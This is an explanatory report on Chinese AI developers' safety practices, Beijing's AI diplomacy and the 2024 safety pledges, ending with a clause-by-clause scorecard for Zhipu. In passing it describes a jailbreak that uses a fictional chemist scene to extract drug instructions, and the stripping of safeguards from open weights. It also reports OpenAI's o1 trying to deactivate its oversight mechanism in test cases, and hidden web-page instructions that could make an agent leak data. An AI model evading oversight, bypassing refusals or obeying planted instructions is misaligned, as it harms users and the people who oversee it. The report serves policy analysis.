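# Chinese AI developers' safety practices compared with Beijing's safety diplomacy

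## The companies, the state bodies and the question

Chinese AI developers' safety practices are the steps that companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu take to find and limit the dangers of their models, from testing a model before release to withholding it. Beijing's safety diplomacy is the Chinese government's campaign for AI that stays safe and under human control, conducted at summits, in United Nations bodies and in talks with other governments. Chinese and US officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing announced a new dialogue as an outcome of Xi's summit with Donald Trump in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that would have to run the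 dialogue.

Whether Beijing's safety diplomacy affects the companies' practices matters outside China too, because many people elsewhere use Chinese models and go without any protection the developers leave out. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes widespread adoption of these models around the world, including in the United States.

### The developers

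A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Chinese frontier developers differ most visibly in whether they give their models away. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own computers and modify it. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's app or its API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

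DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model triggered a one-day loss at the chipmaker Nvidia that was the largest of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek now has two main model lines. V4-Pro went into general release on 13 August 2026 and V4.1-Flash on 10 September, according to the release list that the company keeps updated on its developer site (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone may download V4.1-Flash and use it commercially (Franzen, 2026). The company also runs a chatbot app and sells cheap API access to developers and businesses.

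Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, builds the Qwen models. Its flagship, Qwen4-Max, has closed weights, and customers rent it through Alibaba's cloud service. The company promised that smaller versions would follow, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025.

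Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai and is listed in Hong Kong, sells largely to businesses. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, ranked it third by market share among Chinese providers that sell to businesses. Zhipu released its flagship model, GLM-5.4, first to subscribers of its coding service, on 23 November 2026. The Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026) wrote in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* that Zhipu would open the API after a safety evaluation and planned to publish the weights "responsibly". The API opened nine days later, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's managers expected to launch a far larger model, GLM-5.5, in December.

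Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba, makes the Kimi models and sells chat, office and coding tools to consumers and businesses. It released its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own services in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by 5 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the model to become the strongest open-weight model in the world.

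MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, has a broader catalogue, with video, speech and music models, a coding tool and the companion app Talkie alongside its language models. It released the weights of its newest language model, M3.1 Flash, on 23 October 2026, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported. A Pro version was due to follow.

The other two main developers, Tencent and ByteDance, are much larger internet groups. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, launched Hunyuan 4 in November 2026. It has published the weights of earlier Hunyuan models and serves both cloud clients and users of its own apps. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models. It has generally kept its strongest models closed and sold access through its cloud arm, Volcano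 Engine. Other developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the search company Baidu, are close behind.

### The state bodies

Many Chinese agencies have overlapping responsibilities for frontier AI risks, but none has the specific job of evaluating them.

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data, and registers public generative AI services |
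| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Steers industrial policy and technical standards |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Studies and tests models, as a research institute under MIIT |
| AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) | Brings companies together under MIIT's guidance; led the safety pledge that 17 of them signed in December 2024 |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Issues standards and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework |
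| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Shapes research funding and sometimes represents China at AI safety meetings |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and other trade measures |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and threats to state security, including cyber threats |

The state bodies that talk to foreigners are mostly not the ones that can stop a product. Asia Society judges that the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, MIIT or the security services. The commerce ministry has stronger tools, but the state planning commission can overrule it when strategic technology is at stake. The main clearance a generative AI service needs is registration with the CAC, whose director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's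 Propaganda Department. The regulator with the most power over the companies is therefore mainly concerned with controlling information rather than with the dangers that diplomats discuss.

Other institutions, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, hold the technical knowledge. Since February 2025, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has linked several of them, and its backers present it abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The network does no testing of its own, though some of its members do.

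### Basic terms

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. It did this to make the model less able to write working exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in software to break into it. Open weights make most other safeguards fragile. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't see this happening or recall the model.

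A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards through the wording of a prompt, without changing the weights. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a drug, but then explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice. Singer mentions that an early DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

A model card is a document published with a model that describes how the developer made it, how it was tested and what its limitations are. A useful one might report that the model refused 96 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, and describe the four failures. Launch posts usually contain much less. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot's announcement mostly listed benchmark gains but, unusually, also described the model's reduced hacking ability. He also pointed out that nobody outside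 the company could check the figures until the weights were released.

A company safety framework is a published policy on which risks a developer tests for, what results trigger action and who decides. It covers all of the developer's models, while a model card covers only one. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the weights will stay private until a named committee is satisfied. DeepSeek issued a policy of this type in December 2026.

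Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike misuse, it can happen without a user who intends harm. Singer cites an early sign from the United States, where OpenAI's o1 model tried to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of test cases. The attempts had no consequences, but if a far more capable system succeeded at the same thing in a real deployment, that would be an example of loss of control.

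### Four links from message to conduct

Four things connect Beijing's safety diplomacy to safety testing inside companies: what the state says, what companies sign, what the state requires and what companies do. Any of these can be strong while another is weak, so evidence of one does not establish the others.

State statements would count as a real safety message if officials spoke of severe dangers, such as AI assistance with weapons or loss of control, to Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones. Statements from the CAC or MIIT would be stronger evidence because companies answer to them. A theme that appeared only in foreign ministry statements would be weak evidence, however often the ministry repeated it.

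Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. A domestic pledge that December added sixteen more companies, including DeepSeek. Signing constrains a company only if the text includes terms that an outsider can check, such as a deadline or a danger threshold, and if someone does check. Evidence of such constraint would be a record of signatories keeping their promises, or of someone publicly calling out those that did not.

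The test of what the state requires is whether a binding rule covers severe risks and has consequences. Good evidence would include a refused registration, a fine, or a launch that a regulator postponed because of a dangerous capability. The CAC clearly has the means to enforce such a rule, since a public service needs its clearance. But if its reviewers check a chatbot's answers on politics and never ask whether the model can write an exploit, the link still fails, even though the state requires a great deal of the companies.

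Companies' practices are the hardest to see from outside, and the evidence for them varies in strength. A company's statement that it tested a model is some evidence. Published methods and results are stronger, as are outside tests that reach the same answer. A decision that cost the company money or delayed its work is stronger still, because it took more than a statement. Zhipu made a modest decision of this kind with an earlier model, GLM-5.3. Citing the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, the company spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before it published the weights in August 2026, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Two weeks is a long time in this market. The delay is evidence of effort, but it is little evidence of how hard the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

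### Safe conduct and its causes

Even if Chinese companies act more safely than they used to, Beijing's messages may not be the reason.

*Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's story, reported that Alibaba strengthened the safeguards on Qwen4-Max, its autumn release, after a series of alarming incidents raised worries about open-weight models and cyberattacks. It also reported that Tencent and Moonshot had already taken similar steps. Three companies making similar changes within a short period might suggest that the authorities had told them to, but the companies could equally have been responding to the same news or to each other. Keeping the weights closed also has an obvious commercial motive, since a company that gives its best model away has to compete with everyone else who hosts it. Stanford HAI had already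 called the long-term viability of making money from open weights uncertain.

Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 is ambiguous in the same way. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model as a service to others. The condition may stop companies from deploying a powerful model carelessly at scale, but it also applies to exactly the large cloud companies that could undercut Zhipu's own API.

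Some observations would favour official messaging over these rival explanations. Companies might change their safety practices soon after an official statement, when no incident had alarmed them. Their policies might borrow wording from an official text or cite it as a reason. Developers with close official ties might change more than those without. Comparison with foreign developers would also help. If US companies faced the same incidents and tightened their practices just as much, Beijing's statements would explain little of the change.

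Good behavior by companies is not enough to show that the state influenced them. Even proof of state influence would not show that the state's public messaging mattered, because a state can act in other ways. If the CAC privately told a company to delay a model, the state would have caused the delay, but its speeches might have had nothing to do with it.

Industry can also influence the government. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AIIA, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that these became the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So where company practice matches official language, the officials may have followed the companies.

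## What Beijing says about AI safety and what the word covers

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and faults, while security means protection from people who intend harm. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either or both, and translators have to choose. The pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 has the single word *anquan* in its Chinese title, but the English version has "AI safety and security", as Alex Colville noted for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

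In AI policy, the word has at least four senses. Political security protects the Communist Party's rule, and content security keeps models from producing text that the Party sees as a threat, such as a statement that Taiwan is an independent country. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data, including from attackers who use AI to write malware. Product safety concerns harm to ordinary users, for example when a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or from people losing control of an AI system.

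A regulation on chatbots with humanlike personas, which China began to enforce in July 2026, mixes several of these senses. It bans virtual partners designed to make users dependent, chatbots that pose as doctors, and content that endangers national security. It also bars chatbots from leading minors into "unsafe behaviours". In Chinese regulations that phrase can include support for independent journalism, as Colville explained in *AI Under Heaven*, the newsletter he now writes for ASPI, an Australian think tank.

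"Control" is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies listed political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. So when a Chinese leader says that AI must be "safe and controllable", readers have to infer the meaning from the rest of the text.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 summit

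In October 2023, China set out its general position in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*. Most of the document's safety language is about deliberate misuse and politics. China called for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems.

One passage does address developers, saying that "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. These aims are reasonable, but the text sets no standard of predictability and names nobody to check, so a company could hardly fail to meet them. The initiative also calls for making AI publicly available under open-source terms. A developer that withheld the weights of a dangerous model would serve the aim of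 control at the expense of open access.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is more detailed. It came out that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. Its safety section lists risk assessments, a testing and evaluation system, emergency response, better protection of training data, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. These measures are best suited to data security, product safety and misuse. They could also help against catastrophic risks, but the plan doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

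The plan's most relevant items for makers of open-weight models are an "open-source compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Otherwise, it only encourages companies to cooperate with foreign counterparts on ethics and safety. *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the conference by the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, described the plan's practical effect as uncertain because the conference had issued it, not the central government directly, and nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out.

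Some speakers at the same conference were more specific than the plan. Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu's warning may matter more to companies than Li's statement, because CAICT tests their models and helps write standards, but the speech created no obligation.

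At the next year's conference, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and near the end he mentioned refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

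According to Arcesati, that last phrase was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI, though he had raised it in January when speaking to the Politburo about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, said Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, but Xi had now given it a prominent place.

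What Xi meant is less clear. "Inherent" risks could be flaws in a model's design, which would bring him close to what researchers elsewhere call alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Arcesati thought this possible but not established. She pointed to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, which suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) offers a more political reading, in which human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. These readings are compatible, because a leadership that wants to control everything important also has reason to worry about AI escaping human control.

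The laws and warning systems Xi described are for governments to build, and he asked nothing of developers directly. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China nevertheless expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may put out.

Xi also encouraged "open source" and "openness", which a developer could take as a reason to publish weights. Colville, in the ASPI newsletter, argued that the Chinese slogan he was using dates from 2017 and covers the sharing of research and technology in general. Colville reads it as allowing developers to keep their strongest models closed, and officials had reportedly been discussing limits on foreign access. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that its Qwen 3.8 model would be open, although Qwen 3.7 had been closed. The timing doesn't prove that the speech changed Alibaba's plans, but if it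 did, it moved the company towards wider release rather than greater caution.

The companies' two main regulators also issued documents at the conference. The CAC's initiative on trustworthy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, included security governance over an agent's whole life cycle. MIIT published a plan for ethical AI governance. Both documents, however, were proposals for international cooperation.

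The day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". "Safe" is too general here to assign to one sense, and the ministry's account contains no duties for companies. Chatham House notes that all the founding members are from the Global South, and much of what China offered alongside the agreement was training and access to technology. More countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

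Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced more concrete arrangements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), announced an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

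The list doesn't define an AI incident, which could be an AI-assisted attack by criminals or a system that has escaped its operators. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI". Whatever the channel covers, it would be most useful if companies told their governments quickly when something went wrong, and the published outcomes don't require this.

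### What officials said in between

Nine days before the visit, Beijing rejected a call for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, had urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Asked about this on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

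The remark is weaker evidence of indifference to safety than it looks, because Beijing would have objected to Amodei's essay whatever it thought about the risks. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that in the same essay Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and had pressed for continued US restrictions on chip sales to China. Still, Guo called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and proposed nothing that would hold a developer back.

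State Security Minister Chen Yixin had published a much longer warning the day before in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counted six principal risks in the essay, among them a threat to the political regime. According to Сизов (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, Chen's greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use AI for propaganda and "cognitive warfare". They could, for instance, use deepfakes and automated social media accounts to spread political rumours and deepen social divisions. Chen also wrote about foreign spying and about AI's growing ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and create malware to exploit them.

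Chen's essay therefore belongs mainly to political security, with cybersecurity second. Judged by audience and authority, it is stronger evidence than a diplomatic statement, because a senior security official was writing in the magazine of the companies' own regulator. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks in place soon. A company that took the essay as guidance would have good reason to strengthen its content filters and examine its model's hacking skills, but less reason to test whether the model resists being shut down.

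The November 2026 essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, gave catastrophic risk much more prominence. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also described a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, and a possible threat to human survival. *Qiushi* is written for Party members and officials, so these warnings were not only for foreigners. An essay in a Party journal can show officials which ideas are acceptable and perhaps prepare them for new policy, but it does not legally bind companies.

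### Is Chinese concern converging with concern elsewhere?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argues that *anquan* has taken on a broader meaning in Chinese policy documents. He says it has begun to include concerns common abroad, especially about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), he called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

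Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in 2025, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He was responding to a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city government. Colville recounted in *_China_Chatbot_26* that the lab's researchers had tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards and had not counted politically sensitive answers among them. The paper is good evidence about those researchers' concerns, weaker evidence about the government, and weaker still about companies that had no part in the work.

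In the China Media Project article, Colville objected that shared vocabulary hides different priorities. His main evidence was a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least monthly, and cover 31 kinds of risk. Some of the risks match international lists, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge had contributed to the standards, so Colville thought the standards probably showed what the signatories meant by *anquan*.

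Colville also asked the models for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock praise of government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen named some, but added official talking points. He put only a few questions to three models, and answers to the same question varied. When he repeated the question to DeepSeek's model five times for his newsletter, it gave the stock answer three times and a fairly neutral one twice.

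The examples show that political training affects what the models say, but not that the companies neglect other dangers. A developer can censor answers about Xinjiang and also test whether its models give help with pathogens. Colville himself wrote that Chinese researchers' definitions of safety vary widely once the state's compulsory demands are met. Sheehan has described CAC staff repeatedly questioning new models on the most sensitive political topics of the day. Colville and Sheehan disagree more about which facts to emphasize than about the facts themselves.

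Official language since then has strengthened both positions. Xi's mention of loss of control and the *Qiushi* essay support Sheehan's view that the word now covers more. Clark's stronger claim, that the concerns are the same, is hard to reconcile with Chen's essay, where the first danger is to the Party's control over public opinion.

The senses of *anquan* also differ in how much work they require of companies. For the political sense, developers must test their models with a minimum number of questions and update those questions on a schedule, and a regulator runs tests with its own questions. None of the diplomatic statements requires comparable work from developers on loss of control.

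## The pledges companies signed in 2024

Officials asked little of AI developers, but some developers made their own promises. Outsiders can test a promise if it states who will do what, by when, and how anyone could check. "We will take safety seriously" gives none of these details. If a company instead promises to publish, by 10 February 2025, the test results that would stop it from releasing a model, anyone can look for the document on 11 February.

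Chinese developers signed two sets of promises in 2024, the Seoul commitments in May and the alliance pledge in December.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit they hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to show how they were carrying out the commitments' eight numbered clauses.

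Under clause I, companies pledge to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should also consider results from outside evaluators, including their home governments.

Clause II, the central part of the text, commits each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitoring how close its models are to them. Each company also agrees to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give specific examples. For instance, a company might decide that a model is too dangerous if it can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a nerve agent.

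Clause III of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officially published by the UK government, covers measures to keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or guarding unreleased weights. In clause IV, companies promise to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it, and "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy the model at all. In its press release that day, the UK government highlighted the promise to stop and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it too.

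The other four clauses cover management and openness. Companies pledge to keep improving their methods (V), assign responsibility and resources (VI), tell the public how they are carrying out the earlier clauses (VII), and explain what part governments, academics and others play in assessing risks (VIII).

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to test, because it involves a named company, a document and a date. The promise on thresholds is weaker, because each company chooses its own and could pick one that no model will reach for years. The text also defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind could argue that its models don't count. No outside body is responsible for checking whether companies keep these promises.

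Under the pledge, companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and share with those actors the details they cannot publish. Zhipu could therefore keep part of its promise in private conversations with Chinese officials, without foreigners knowing, but it would still have to publish a framework.

The summit's organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer writes that they approached several beforehand, and he did not think the companies' absence necessarily meant they lacked interest. The UK government added four companies to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the US companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba,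 Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot never joined.

### The alliance pledge

Far more Chinese companies signed the AIIA's domestic pledge. An English text and the list of signatories are in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The seventeen were:

- the internet groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine
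- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
- the equipment maker Huawei and the security company 360
- the state telecom groups China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary

The English list uses literal translations of some company names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest". Moonshot is on neither this list nor the Seoul one.

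The pledge has six commitments. In the first, companies promise to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risks throughout development and deployment. They also promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate precautions when they release open-source models.

The second commitment is to test models before every release or update, using red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A test of whether a model gives sound medical advice would fit these priorities better than a test of whether it helps someone culture a pathogen. A company could also count the political test questions that the CAC's standards require toward this commitment.

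The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), encrypt operational data and control access to it. They also promise to attack their own systems regularly to find weaknesses, and to prepare for incidents. In the fifth, they commit to disclosing their safety measures and their models' abilities, limitations and risks. In the sixth, they promise to conduct research, including on possible "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

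Some of these commitments are specific enough to check. Anyone could ask a company who its safety leader is and whether red-teamers tested its latest model. But the pledge has no deadlines, and a few general sentences in a service agreement could count as telling the public about risks.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets, explains and monitors its own | Only "realistic" baselines, with no reference to intolerable risk |
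| Promise to stop | No development or deployment if risk cannot stay below the threshold | None |
| Publication | A safety framework covering severe risks | Safety measures and information about models |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Testing before release | Yes, including for severe and novel threats | Yes, with emphasis on reliability and particular industries |
| Outside evaluators | Companies consider their results as appropriate | No mention |
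| Responsibility | Companies assign roles and resources | A safety leader and a specialised team |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Mainly protection of unreleased weights | Detailed promises on data, access, security tests and incidents |

Singer found the two texts similar, and in places identical, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. He also pointed out the Chinese pledge's main gap, its lack of red lines. He thinks Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to be overregulating after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. That is plausible, though the companies had their own reasons to avoid a promise that could force them to cancel a product.

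The alliance pledge is better than the Seoul text in some respects. It covers open-source releases, which matter most for Chinese models and which the Seoul text neglects. MIIT's backing may also give it more weight with Chinese companies than a document from two foreign governments. But it leaves out the parts of the Seoul text most likely to stop a dangerous release.

### Later versions and the missing scorecard

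At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CAICT's Yu Xiaohui, who is also the AIIA's secretary-general, led the launch of an expanded version of the 2024 pledges. It is now presented as an initiative of CnAISDA's members. The security news site Secrss (2025) republished CAICT's announcement with the full text in Chinese and English.

The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education. It also strengthens the language on misuse. In the sixth commitment, companies promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which could include weapons, although the text doesn't mention them. The revision drops the earlier promise to study uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the pledge's nearest reference to loss of control.

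The baselines remained vague. They are "realistic" in the English text, but in the Chinese they "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), which leaves each company to decide what it needs. The pledges still included no thresholds, deadlines or promises to stop.

DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by specialists who had studied CnAISDA. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers by a US non-profit, links DeepSeek to the July 2025 text. The index may be citing the latest version of a pledge that DeepSeek had signed in its original form. The AI Frontiers article is better evidence because it specifically addresses who took part in the second round. It doesn't explain DeepSeek's absence. The company may have objected to the text, or it may just have been a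 small company with no interest in ceremonies.

A third pledge followed in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. The AIIA led this effort too, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. Within weeks, the rapid spread of an agent called OpenClaw led Chinese cybersecurity agencies to warn about malicious plugins and about hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The AIIA responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests.

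CAICT promised in 2025 to follow up the main pledge through disclosure and testing. In its announcement, CAICT reported that foreign participants had praised the companies' progress, but it gave no results for any company. CAICT tests models, and in February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, it has historically published results without naming the companies. In early 2026, for example, it reported that many agents on phones and other devices struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. Such results give some information about the industry but don't show whether Alibaba or Tencent kept its pledge.

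CAICT and the AIIA may know more than they publish, and a private warning from an institute under MIIT could be quite effective. But a public scorecard would let customers and foreign governments reward the companies that comply. Without one, companies gain much the same reputation by signing as by complying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, highlighted the voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, China Daily reported in February 2026.

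### Scoring Zhipu

Zhipu is the best test case because it signed both pledges in 2024 and had almost nine months to prepare for the Paris deadline. It missed that deadline, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a US organisation that evaluates AI models, included it among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. Under the Seoul text, the framework was how a signatory showed that it met each of the eight clauses. In February 2025 Zhipu had therefore not shown that it met any of them, though it may have done some of the work privately.

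Sources since then conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described it that November as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's July 2026 index lists Zhipu without a published framework, as does a later copy of the list by METR, so the November entry was probably a mistake.

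The 2026 evidence supports somewhat better scores on some clauses. Much of it comes from the index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, and from Zhipu's own answers to the institute's survey. The rest concerns GLM-5.3, released in August 2026.

| Seoul clause | Score in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Partly met | Zhipu reported testing how a model behaves after retraining for deception or autonomy, and evaluated GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. The index's reviewers still gave it an F for risk assessment |
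| II. Set thresholds | Not met | No published thresholds |
| III. Plan safeguards | Not met | No published plan linking safeguards to thresholds |
| IV. Know when to stop | Partly met | Zhipu reported an emergency plan and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, but has no published promise to stop |
| V. Keep improving | Partly met | The reviewers credited it with some safety research built into products |
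| VI. Assign responsibility | Partly met | Zhipu reported a named incident commander, but the reviewers found no clear governance structure |
| VII. Tell the public | Partly met | It was the only one of three Chinese companies to answer the survey, but has no published framework |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Not met | It reported emergency contacts with government agencies, but no published account of how outsiders help assess risks |

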